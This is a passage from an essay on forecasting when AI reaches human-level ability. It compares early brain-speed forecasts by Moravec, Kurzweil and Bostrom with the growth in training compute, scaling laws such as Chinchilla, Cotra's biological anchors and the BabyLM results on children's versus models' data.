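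Neuroscientists have still not settled how the brain learns, and developers train today's largest language models by backpropagation. Bostrom had identified the large compute demands of training, which later came to dominate the field, but he took them as a reason to look for another method and did not estimate their size. He was also less confident about the overall forecast than the paper's abstract suggests. In a 2008 postscript, he wrote that he had meant to set out the case for superhuman AI by 2033, and that he put its probability at less than 50 per cent.

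Bostrom's plan was to start with a child's brain structure and use the brain's learning rules. Such a machine should need about as much experience as a child, so it was reasonable for him to ignore the compute needed for training. He added that later machines could load the first one's connection strengths, so only the first would have to be trained. The same reasoning applies to Kurzweil's plan, but much less well to Moravec's, because Moravec did not intend to copy the brain's learning rules.

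### What a childhood costs

If a computer runs as fast as a brain and learns as much from each hour of experience as a child does, it can reach adult ability in about 20 years on the same hardware that will later run the adult mind. A forecast based only on when computers reach brain speed therefore assumes, without saying so, that the machine learns as efficiently as a human and that its developer either waits for it to mature or finds the extra computing power to train it faster.

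Without those assumptions, the speed that the developer needs for training is:

speed for training = brain speed × years of experience needed ÷ years allowed

A developer who wants to complete a 20-year childhood in one year needs a computer 20 times as fast as the brain. If the machine also needs 1,000 times as much experience as a child, the computer must be 20,000 times as fast. Both figures assume that the brain's speed already includes the computation involved in learning, as it does in Carlsmith's estimate.

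Moravec's reply to Hanson offers a way to see how far this would move a date. In the simple model he used there, the cost of computing halves every year, and researchers achieve AI in the year their workstations reach brain speed, which leaves no time for training. Suppose instead that they begin training in that year, on a fixed annual budget, and keep replacing their hardware as it improves. The delays are then as follows (own arithmetic, with a childhood of 20 years and perfect use of the added speed):

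| Experience the machine needs | Speed needed to train it in one year | Delay after hardware reaches brain speed |
|---|---|---|
| One childhood | 20 brains | About 4 years |
| 10 childhoods | 200 brains | About 7 years |
| 1,000 childhoods | 20,000 brains | About 14 years |

If the cost of computing halves every 18 months instead, the first delay grows to about 5 years and the last to about 20. Allowing for a single childhood of learning therefore changes forecasts that cover several decades only slightly. Allowing for inefficient learning can change them a lot, but only a very inefficient learner would move the date as much as Moravec's choice between a $10 million machine and a $1,000 one.

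A developer can also avoid the delay by spending more. At $1,000 per brain, 20,000 brains cost $20 million, roughly the price of the supercomputer that Moravec thought nobody would devote to AI. His 1,000-fold factory computer takes the same approach on a smaller scale, and could give a robot the equivalent of 50 childhoods in one year. That is the only figure in these early texts that allows for a machine that learns less efficiently than a child.

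A faster processor speeds up learning only if experience also arrives faster. The machine Bostrom described, with its cameras and robot limbs, would get one hour of experience per hour however fast its processor was. To supply experience faster, a developer needs recordings, text, simulations, or many robots that pool what they learn. Kurzweil's computers that read everything and Moravec's robots that rehearse in simulation would both get experience faster, although neither man presented them as a way to shorten training.

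The calculation also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. If a laboratory has to train 100 designs to find one that works, the total computation rises a hundredfold, even if each design learns as well as a child. Different laboratories could train the designs in parallel, as in Moravec's model with its 1,000 researchers, but someone would still have to pay to train them all.

### Shane Legg's forecast

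Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, adopted Kurzweil's argument and later gave a version that does not assume that the computer learns as efficiently as a human. He has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. He told TIME in 2023 that he first made this forecast more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer who had just read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

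Legg described his reasoning the same year to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Around 2001, the book persuaded him that the world's computing power and stock of data would both keep growing exponentially for a few decades. Algorithms that could use both would become increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find them. Better algorithms would make the data and computers more valuable and attract more investment. During the 2020s, it should then become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected "big things" to start happening then, and eventually to lead to human-level AI.

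This argument bases the arrival date of AI on the scale of training and does not use the speed of the brain. It also allows for machines that learn less efficiently than people, because they can compensate with more experience. If Legg reasoned this way in 2001, he anticipated much of the later shift from runtime compute to training compute.

His writing from the period supports only part of this account. Legg (2009) began his annual review of predictions for 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, with a graph of the fastest supercomputers and predicted that they would reach about 1e18 FLOP/s by 2020. (Frontier was the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass that speed, in 2022.) He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought more computing power would help them search and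 let them use less efficient algorithms.

His optimism about the algorithms came largely from neuroscience. Leading researchers had told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and would understand it within ten years. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain the cortex soon, but guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within a decade, from work such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. He had also read that graphics processors could train these networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. He did not mention the growth of data in the post or compare a machine's experience with a human lifetime.

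Legg made a similar argument in a talk in London that October. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s: desktop computers would run at a petaFLOP/s, researchers would have powerful algorithms based on deep belief networks, and they would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then build brain-like systems on their desktops, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. So Legg was already considering what happens when a laboratory moves a learning system to a much bigger machine, but Wood does not list growth in data among the assumptions.

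Legg's dates changed much less than his stated reasons. In the 2009 post, he wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he set out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 remained the most likely year and the average was 2028. He was 90 per cent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range required an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed neuroscience, AI design and the growth of computing power together, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they might be a biased sample. He has kept to his forecast since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same odds for a system that can do the cognitive tasks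 most people typically do, which is close to the definition of human-level AI he gave Patel.

Legg may have had an argument about data in 2001 that is missing from the blog post and another person's summary of a talk. The post was a yearly update, and he may have left out what he took for granted. Still, he wrote at length about neuroscience in 2009 but left it out when he explained the forecast to Patel. By then, language models trained on trillions of words had made the argument about data look prescient, and people tend to remember the reasons that turned out well. The 2009 post is good evidence that he expected more computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. The evidence for the comparison with a human lifetime of experience is his own recollection about two decades later.

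## Why did deep learning make total training compute the figure to forecast?

When Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom made their forecasts, training a learning system took so little computation that it hardly delayed AI progress. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of milestone systems going back to 1952. On their trend line, a typical system of 2010 took about 2e14 FLOP. A computer running at 1e14 operations per second, Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain, would have trained it in two seconds. The same computer would need about 80 minutes to train AlexNet, an image classifier that helped make deep learning popular in 2012, 100 years to train GPT-3, and 160,000 years to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 (own arithmetic, from published estimates).

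Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A developer trains the network once, then fixes its parameters and copies them to every machine that will run it, much as Moravec planned for his robots. On a computer ten times as fast, the trained network gives the same answers in a tenth of the time. Its answers improve only if it uses the extra speed to reason for longer, which became an important option for language models in 2024. Otherwise the developer has to do more training, and the compute required for that training determines when a better system can exist.

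### How OpenAI measured training

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, argued that forecasters should watch the compute used to train a single model. Amodei and Hernandez expected this number to follow the power of the best models more closely than chip speed or the capacity of the largest data centre would. Data centre capacity is a poor guide because a single training run can use only a limited number of chips in parallel.

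Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that runs at 1e15 operations per second for a day, or about 1e20 operations.

They estimated each total in one of two ways, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. If a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by an assumed speed of about a third of each chip's peak. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics processors for five to six days, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058.

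Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase. Better chips accounted for part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Large experiments typically used 1 to 8 graphics processors from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016.

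Moravec had described the opposite pattern, in which shrinking budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS for some thirty years. An OpenAI addendum that extends the data back to 1959 finds that training compute doubled about every two years from then until 2012. Both accounts can be true, because total compute can grow without faster machines if programs run for longer. The earliest training runs were also tiny. The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues starts at 3e4 FLOP, which a 1-MIPS machine could do in a fraction of a second.

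Amodei and Hernandez chose compute partly because they could measure it, whereas new algorithms and data are hard to track. They also listed important results that had used little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 8e18 FLOP. OpenAI later used some 40,000 times as much compute (own arithmetic) to train GPT-3, which has the same basic design. Training compute measures how far a developer has scaled up an idea like the transformer, but not the value of the idea itself.

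### How fast training compute has grown

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out within two months that growth at the 2018 rate would soon become unaffordable. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 500-fold between the two systems (own arithmetic).

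Sevilla and colleagues used a larger dataset to explain the discrepancy. Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line to 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues had 123 and saw two groups after 2015. Most systems followed one trend, while a few very large ones, starting with AlphaGo, used about a hundred times as much compute. A single line fitted to a small sample that ends with the very large systems rises too steeply. Sevilla and colleagues admitted that they first sorted systems into the two groups by intuition and later justified this with a statistical threshold.

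| Series | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular systems | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

The research institute Epoch AI, which now maintains this series, updated it in 2024 with three times as much data. Epoch AI dropped the division into two groups and looked at models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The second figure excludes two versions of AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to simulate games for training data.

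Epoch AI also checked whether the trend would have predicted later models. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in May 2020 gives 1e25 by March 2023 and 4e25 by December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models released in those months used 2e25 (GPT-4) and 5e25 (Google's Gemini Ultra). The fit is good, but Epoch AI chose the growth rate after seeing the data. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to allow for anything from threefold to sevenfold growth a year.

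According to the latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). Forecasting training compute therefore largely means forecasting how much developers will spend. Moravec had considered this too, but he expected spending on a single AI system to stay small.

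Epoch AI's estimate of about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 is the largest published figure for a single model's training compute. It was already the largest in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it. At fivefold annual growth, a training run should have exceeded it well before October 2026. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly, or developers no longer reveal enough for outsiders to estimate them.

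There is some evidence for both explanations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a very large run would occupy most companies' chips for months, and they have found cheaper ways to improve their models. Companies also now disclose little about training compute. Epoch AI had to estimate the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which gives a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. It labels its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 speculative.

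### What more training buys

The best evidence that compute makes models better comes from experiments in which researchers changed the scale of training and kept the rest of the method nearly fixed. The rising trend in training compute doesn't prove this, because the field also gained money, data, researchers and ideas over the same years, and any of these might have produced the progress.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss fell along a power law as they increased the parameters, the text or the training compute, provided the other two did not hold it back. In a power law, each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies the other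 by the same factor. When they divided the compute well between size and text, the relation was

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent (own arithmetic). The gain is small but regular, and the trend held over several orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

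Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but a forecaster wants to know what a system can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. A forecaster can use their results to estimate roughly how well a larger model will predict text, but not the loss at which it could do a scientist's job.

They also recommended that anyone with ten times the compute train a network about five times as large on only about twice as much text, and concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data". But beyond roughly 1e24 FLOP, their equations predicted a lower loss than so little text should allow. They took this as a sign that the laws would break down by then, or that models would have learned all they could from text.

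Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate as the compute budget increases, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and used three estimation methods, all of which implied similar growth rates for parameters and text. In the most direct method, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP, trained models of different sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

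Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through. A model stopped partway has not had the small final adjustments, so it has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. This distorted the comparison between short and long runs. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

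Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much text. The table compares the two with GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Running cost per token (FLOP) | MMLU score |
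|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2e23 | 3.5e11 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0e23 | 5.6e11 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 | 1.4e11 | 67.6% |

(The two compute columns are own arithmetic, from the 6ND and 2N rules.)

Chinchilla has the highest score of the three models but needs the least computing speed to run, so a forecaster who ranked them by that speed would put the best one last. Training compute is a better measure because it separates GPT-3 from the other two, but differences in training compute don't account for Chinchilla's lead over Gopher. That lead depends on how the developer divided the compute budget between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is limited because it involves only two large runs with equal budgets.

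*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data from the 400 models and challenged Hoffmann and colleagues' narrow margins of error, which for one method put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore best read as an approximation.

In a 2022 guide to Ajeya Cotra's forecast, Epoch AI justifies the focus on compute by noting that many successful deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could train them on faster machines. Training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 44 since 2012. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to greater scale. Even a perfect forecast of training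 compute would therefore miss a good deal of progress, since the other third came from elsewhere.

### From running speed to training cost

The two rules for a network's costs show how far a forecast can go wrong if it considers only running speed. With N parameters, D training tokens and a running speed of v tokens per second, the compute that training used could run one copy of the network for

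6ND ÷ 2Nv = 3D/v seconds

If the developer follows Chinchilla's rule, D is about 20N, and the ratio becomes

3 × 20N ÷ v = 60N/v seconds

The ratio is then proportional to the size of the network.

A network with 3e14 parameters that processes ten tokens a second needs 2 × 3e14 × 10, or 6e15 FLOP/s, to run, which is between Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and Kurzweil's. Under the rule, it needs 6e15 tokens of training text, so training takes 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1e31 FLOP. The ratio of training compute to runtime compute per second is 1.8e15 seconds, or 57 million years (own arithmetic).

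Training this network in one year takes 57 million times the computing speed needed to run it. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months and the budget stays the same, a developer who can just afford to run the network must wait about 39 years to afford to train it in one year. At the same rate of improvement, the delay was 20 years for the earlier example of a machine that needed 1,000 childhoods of experience. This network would train on as much text as it could read in 19 million years at its running speed, or nearly a million 20-year childhoods (own arithmetic). Developers can shorten the delay by spending more, as they have done since 2012.

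The same calculation gives a training cost for each of the early brain estimates, if one supposes that a network running at that speed, at ten tokens a second, would match a brain:

| Running speed (FLOP/s) | Source of the speed | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Moravec, 1988 | 5e11 | 3e25 | 95,000 |
| 1e14 | Moravec, 1998 | 5e12 | 3e27 | 950,000 |
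| 1e15 | Carlsmith, 2020 | 5e13 | 3e29 | 9.5 million |
| 2e16 | Kurzweil, 2001 | 1e15 | 1.2e32 | 190 million |

(Own arithmetic.)

Training compute rises with the square of runtime compute, because a network twice as large also needs twice as much text. Any error in the estimate of the brain's compute is therefore squared as well. Kurzweil's estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate, so it implies four million times as much training compute. Uncertainty about the brain that would shift a runtime forecast by a decade or two can shift a training forecast by twice as much.

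The first row is close to the compute that developers used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in 2023, and the second is about six times the estimate for Grok 4. The table assumes that equal compute per second brings equal ability, so neither comparison shows that a model has reached or is near the level of a brain. The figures also depend on the choice of ten tokens a second. With the same compute per second, a network that processes one token a second can have ten times as many parameters and needs a hundred times as much training compute.

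The larger figures apply Chinchilla's rule far beyond the evidence for it. A network of 3e14 parameters is nearly 20,000 times as large as the largest that Hoffmann and colleagues used to derive the rule. They also saw signs that the rule overestimates the best network size for large compute budgets. If so, a network of a given size should be trained on even more text than the rule calls for, which would take more compute. There may not be enough text to supply even the 6e15 tokens that the rule calls for, over 4,000 times what Chinchilla used.

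Running such a network would also require a lot of memory. About 50 of the $699 graphics cards of 2020 could in theory perform 6e15 operations per second, but the parameters would fill 600 terabytes at two bytes each (own arithmetic), far more than those cards can hold.

### Where the rule has bent

Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's rule closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule's 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a small network trained on far more text than the rule recommends.

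Within limits, developers can reduce the compute needed to run a network by training a smaller one for longer, so a given ability does not correspond to a single level of runtime compute. Suppose a developer uses Chinchilla's training compute to train a network a tenth of the size, with 7 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens. Each token then takes a tenth as much compute to process, and the training compute could run the network at ten tokens a second for about 133,000 years, up from 13,000 for Chinchilla (own arithmetic). The smaller network will be somewhat less able, because the compute is no longer divided in the best way between parameters and tokens. To make up for this, the developer has to train it for longer still.

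Sparse models, often called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that uses an eighth of them needs about an eighth of the arithmetic, both to run and to train on a given text. The ratio of 3D/v seconds stays the same, but all the parameters still have to fit in memory. Chinchilla's rule came from networks that use every parameter for every token, so it doesn't establish how much text a sparse model should be trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues mention early sparse models with more than a trillion parameters. They also cite evidence that the advantage of sparse models shrinks at very large sizes, but say it may understate the benefit because the models were all trained on the same amount of text.

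The third departure is reinforcement learning after pre-training, the initial training on text. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model now generates much of its own training material. Generating each token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it takes roughly another 6N (own arithmetic), so the total depends on how many attempts the developer runs. AlphaGo Zero had already learned this way, from games against itself.

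Transformer reports that companies have moved compute into improving models after pre-training, and that for a time this gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks, is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so reinforcement learning cannot explain all of the difference. Still, a forecaster who used the 2020 scaling laws and counted only pre-training would have expected slower progress.

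The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. The first developer to build a new kind of system has to run these experiments, but developers who repeat a known method can skip many of them.

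## How large a training run is one human lifetime?

The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain's speed is to multiply that speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 1e24 FLOP between birth and full working ability. A forecaster who relies on this total, called the lifetime anchor, assumes that a machine can learn what an adult knows with about as much computation as a human brain uses to learn it.

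Counting only the years up to age 18, or leaving out sleep, lowers the total by less than half. The brain's speed makes much more difference, because Carlsmith's main method gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and any error in the speed changes the anchor by the same factor.

### When training runs passed one lifetime

The table shows the compute of one lifetime under each early brain estimate, which is the estimate multiplied by 1e9 seconds. It also shows how many of these lifetimes would fit into the training of GPT-3 (about 3e23 FLOP), GPT-4 (about 2e25) and Grok 4 (about 5e26), which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run.

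| Brain estimate | One lifetime (FLOP) | Lifetimes in GPT-3 | Lifetimes in GPT-4 | Lifetimes in Grok 4 | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 1e13 | 1e22 | 30 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 2017, AlphaGo Zero |
| Moravec, 1998: 1e14 | 1e23 | 3 | 200 | 5,000 | 2017, AlphaGo Zero |
| Carlsmith, 2020: 1e15 | 1e24 | 0.3 | 20 | 500 | 2022, PaLM |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2e16 | 2e25 | 0.015 | 1 | 25 | 2023, GPT-4 |
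| Bostrom, 1998, high estimate: 1e17 | 1e26 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 5 | 2025, Grok 3 |

(Own arithmetic, rounded.)

Training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6e23 FLOP. Language models did not pass 1e23 FLOP until 2020. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, took about 2.5e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, which is level with Kurzweil's line. It based that estimate on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision. Gemini Ultra passed the same line more clearly at the end of 2023, with about 5e25 FLOP. Early in 2025, xAI's Grok 3 went well past Bostrom's line, with an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

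The brain estimates in the table span four orders of magnitude, yet the crossing dates span only eight years, because training compute was growing so fast.

### Carey's childhood milestone

Ryan Carey used a version of the anchor in 2018, when he asked which landmarks the growth in training compute would soon pass. He considered the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to age 18. He argued that a machine with that much compute should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can do if it also had a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge, and similar data.

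Carey took his brain speeds from a collection by AI Impacts. At the lowest speed, 3e13 FLOP/s, which he credited to Moravec, a childhood amounts to about 200 petaflop/s-days of compute. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much. At the median speed, 1e18 FLOP/s, which corresponds to simulating the electrical behaviour of every neuron in some detail, a childhood amounts to 7 million petaflop/s-days, or about 6e26 FLOP. Carey calculated that the largest experiment would reach that figure within three and a half years if compute kept growing at the 2018 rate. Growth slowed, and Grok 4 came close to it only in 2025, seven years after he wrote.

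Carey also considered a machine that learns more slowly than a person, such as AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of play, or 16 times the length of a childhood. At the 2018 rate of growth, reaching 16 times as much compute would have taken only 14 more months.

Carey was unsure whether this second milestone was too high or too low. It may be too low because a machine should need more examples to learn general intelligence than to learn one board game. But AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which studied human games first, needed about a tenth as many games, so the milestone may instead be too high. At Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, which Carey did not have, 300 years comes to about 9e24 FLOP (own arithmetic). Training GPT-4 took more than twice that.

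### Cotra's adjustment

Ajeya Cotra made the childhood comparison one of six formal hypotheses in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She tried to estimate the compute needed to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the childhood hypothesis, she multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds to get 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

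She did not take 1e24 as her estimate. Even supposing that the lifetime was the right place to start, she thought a developer would probably need about 1,000 times as much, which raised the median to 1e27. She chose the factor "somewhat arbitrarily" but had four reasons for a large one:

- Developers were already training models on far more experience than a person gets. By her estimate, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience.
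- Training compute rises with the square of runtime compute, so any inefficiency in the design of the network counts twice.
- Engineers do worse against nature in making things than in running them. A brief comparison by Paul Christiano found that human technologies typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thought that training was more like manufacturing.
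- Babies may start life with expectations about faces, language and the behaviour of objects. A developer would have to find out how to build these in, or the model would have to learn them.

Her estimate had a long tail towards higher values and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, so it gave a substantial probability to training runs that companies could already afford. Since nobody had yet produced a transformative model, she ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and discounted values between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30 per cent of the probability and moved the median to 1e28.

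Cotra then gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5 per cent. She saw two ways it could be true and thought both unlikely. In the first, a transformative model would be at least a thousand times smaller than the brain and learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds. It would have to be far more efficient than anything natural selection had produced. In the second, the model would be about as large as a brain, but researchers would have to find a way, within a few years, to train it on vastly less data than known trends implied.

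Her other objection was economic. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have paid hundreds of times as much. If a few hundred million dollars were enough to train a system that transformed the world economy, someone should already have done it, or investors should at least have valued AI companies far more highly. The hypothesis also implied that annual economic growth could jump from 3 per cent to 30 per cent without passing through the rates in between.

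The economic objection is strong only if companies know how to turn compute into such a machine, because a missing algorithm would explain equally well why nobody had built it. It is therefore good evidence that 1e24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2020, which is the question Cotra asked, but weak evidence about how much compute a better method would need.

### What crossing the line showed

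Developers have since trained AI systems with more than one lifetime of compute, an experiment that Cotra could only reason about. AlphaGo Zero used more than a lifetime of training compute on either of Moravec's estimates, but learned only to play Go. GPT-4 used 20 times the compute of a lifetime on Carlsmith's estimate. It wrote fluently and passed professional examinations, but it could not take over an ordinary office job. On Moravec's or Carlsmith's estimate of the brain, one lifetime of compute was therefore not enough to produce general adult ability with the methods available between 2017 and 2023.

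These runs met only Carey's condition about compute. They are weak evidence about a machine that meets all the conditions, since none of these systems learned as a brain does or from what a child experiences. The shortfall must come from one or more of the algorithm, the built-in knowledge, the data and the brain estimate, which would be too low if the true figure were nearer to Bostrom's 1e17 than to Carlsmith's.

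At a reading speed of three tokens a second, GPT-3 uses about 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Its training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read at that speed, and the backward pass tripled the compute. Training therefore used 100 × 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 lifetimes of brain compute (own arithmetic). A child uses a similar total, but with a vastly larger network and far less data.

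Developers could not simply copy the child's allocation of compute between network size and data. A network that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and processes ten tokens a second has 5e13 parameters, for which Chinchilla's rule recommends 1e15 tokens of training text. In 30 years of nonstop reading, it would process only 1e10 tokens. A forecaster who expects such a network to reach adult ability in one lifetime is therefore assuming that it can learn from a hundred-thousandth of the recommended text (own arithmetic). This gap is the main reason the lifetime anchor and the scaling laws lead to such different estimates, although the rule does not set a minimum amount of data.

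There is only weak evidence for the anchor in the fact that language models became widely useful in 2022 and 2023, just as training runs passed Carlsmith's and Kurzweil's lines. The lines are spread from 2017 to 2025, so almost any breakthrough of the period would have fallen near one of them. In the scaling experiments, prediction also improved smoothly with compute, with no sign of a special threshold at one lifetime.

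Cotra's adjusted estimate is higher, and training runs so far provide less evidence about it. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is half of her first median and a twentieth of her second. Both medians assume 2020 algorithms. Algorithms have since improved, so each operation achieves more, and the most recent runs may be closer to her medians than they look.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children need fewer than 100 million words to learn language, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, GPT-3 was trained on some 2,000 times as many words as a child hears, and Chinchilla on about 10,000 times as many (own arithmetic).

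Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 is much lower because she imagined somebody reading at full speed, day and night, for 32 years. Children take in language far more slowly. Her method suits a calculation in which the brain is always running, but it understates how much more language GPT-3 received than a child does.

However, children learn from more than words. Moravec describes each retina as sending the brain about a million signals ten times a second. Over 1e9 seconds, that is 1e16 signals per eye, roughly 30,000 times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training (own arithmetic). A child might therefore get more data than a language model, in another form. But most of these signals repeat what came a moment before, so the raw count exaggerates how much a child can learn from them. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't be essential to either,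 though these children still learn a great deal from hearing, touch and acting on things.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how far improved methods can close the gap in words between children and language models. In the first round, in 2023, entrants trained language models on a fixed collection of either 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and writing for children. The organisers tested the models on language understanding and on grammar, for instance by checking whether they gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. Warstadt and colleagues report that the competition drew more than 30 submissions. The best used an improved network design and did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants presented simple text before difficult text to imitate a child's progress, but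 this mostly didn't help.

So learning the grammar of a language does not require trillions of words, and a good part of the gap comes from methods that nobody had tuned for small amounts of data. The result does not extend to everything a teenager knows, because the tests cover sentences and short passages, and a model can do well on them without being able to plan a journey or learn a trade.

The rules limited entrants' data but not their compute, and many entrants trained their models on the same text repeatedly. The organisers of the 2024 round found a strong relationship between the compute entrants used and their models' scores, even when the amount of text was the same. So more compute can make up for some missing data, at least at this small scale. For the 2025 round, the organisers allowed at most ten passes through the text.

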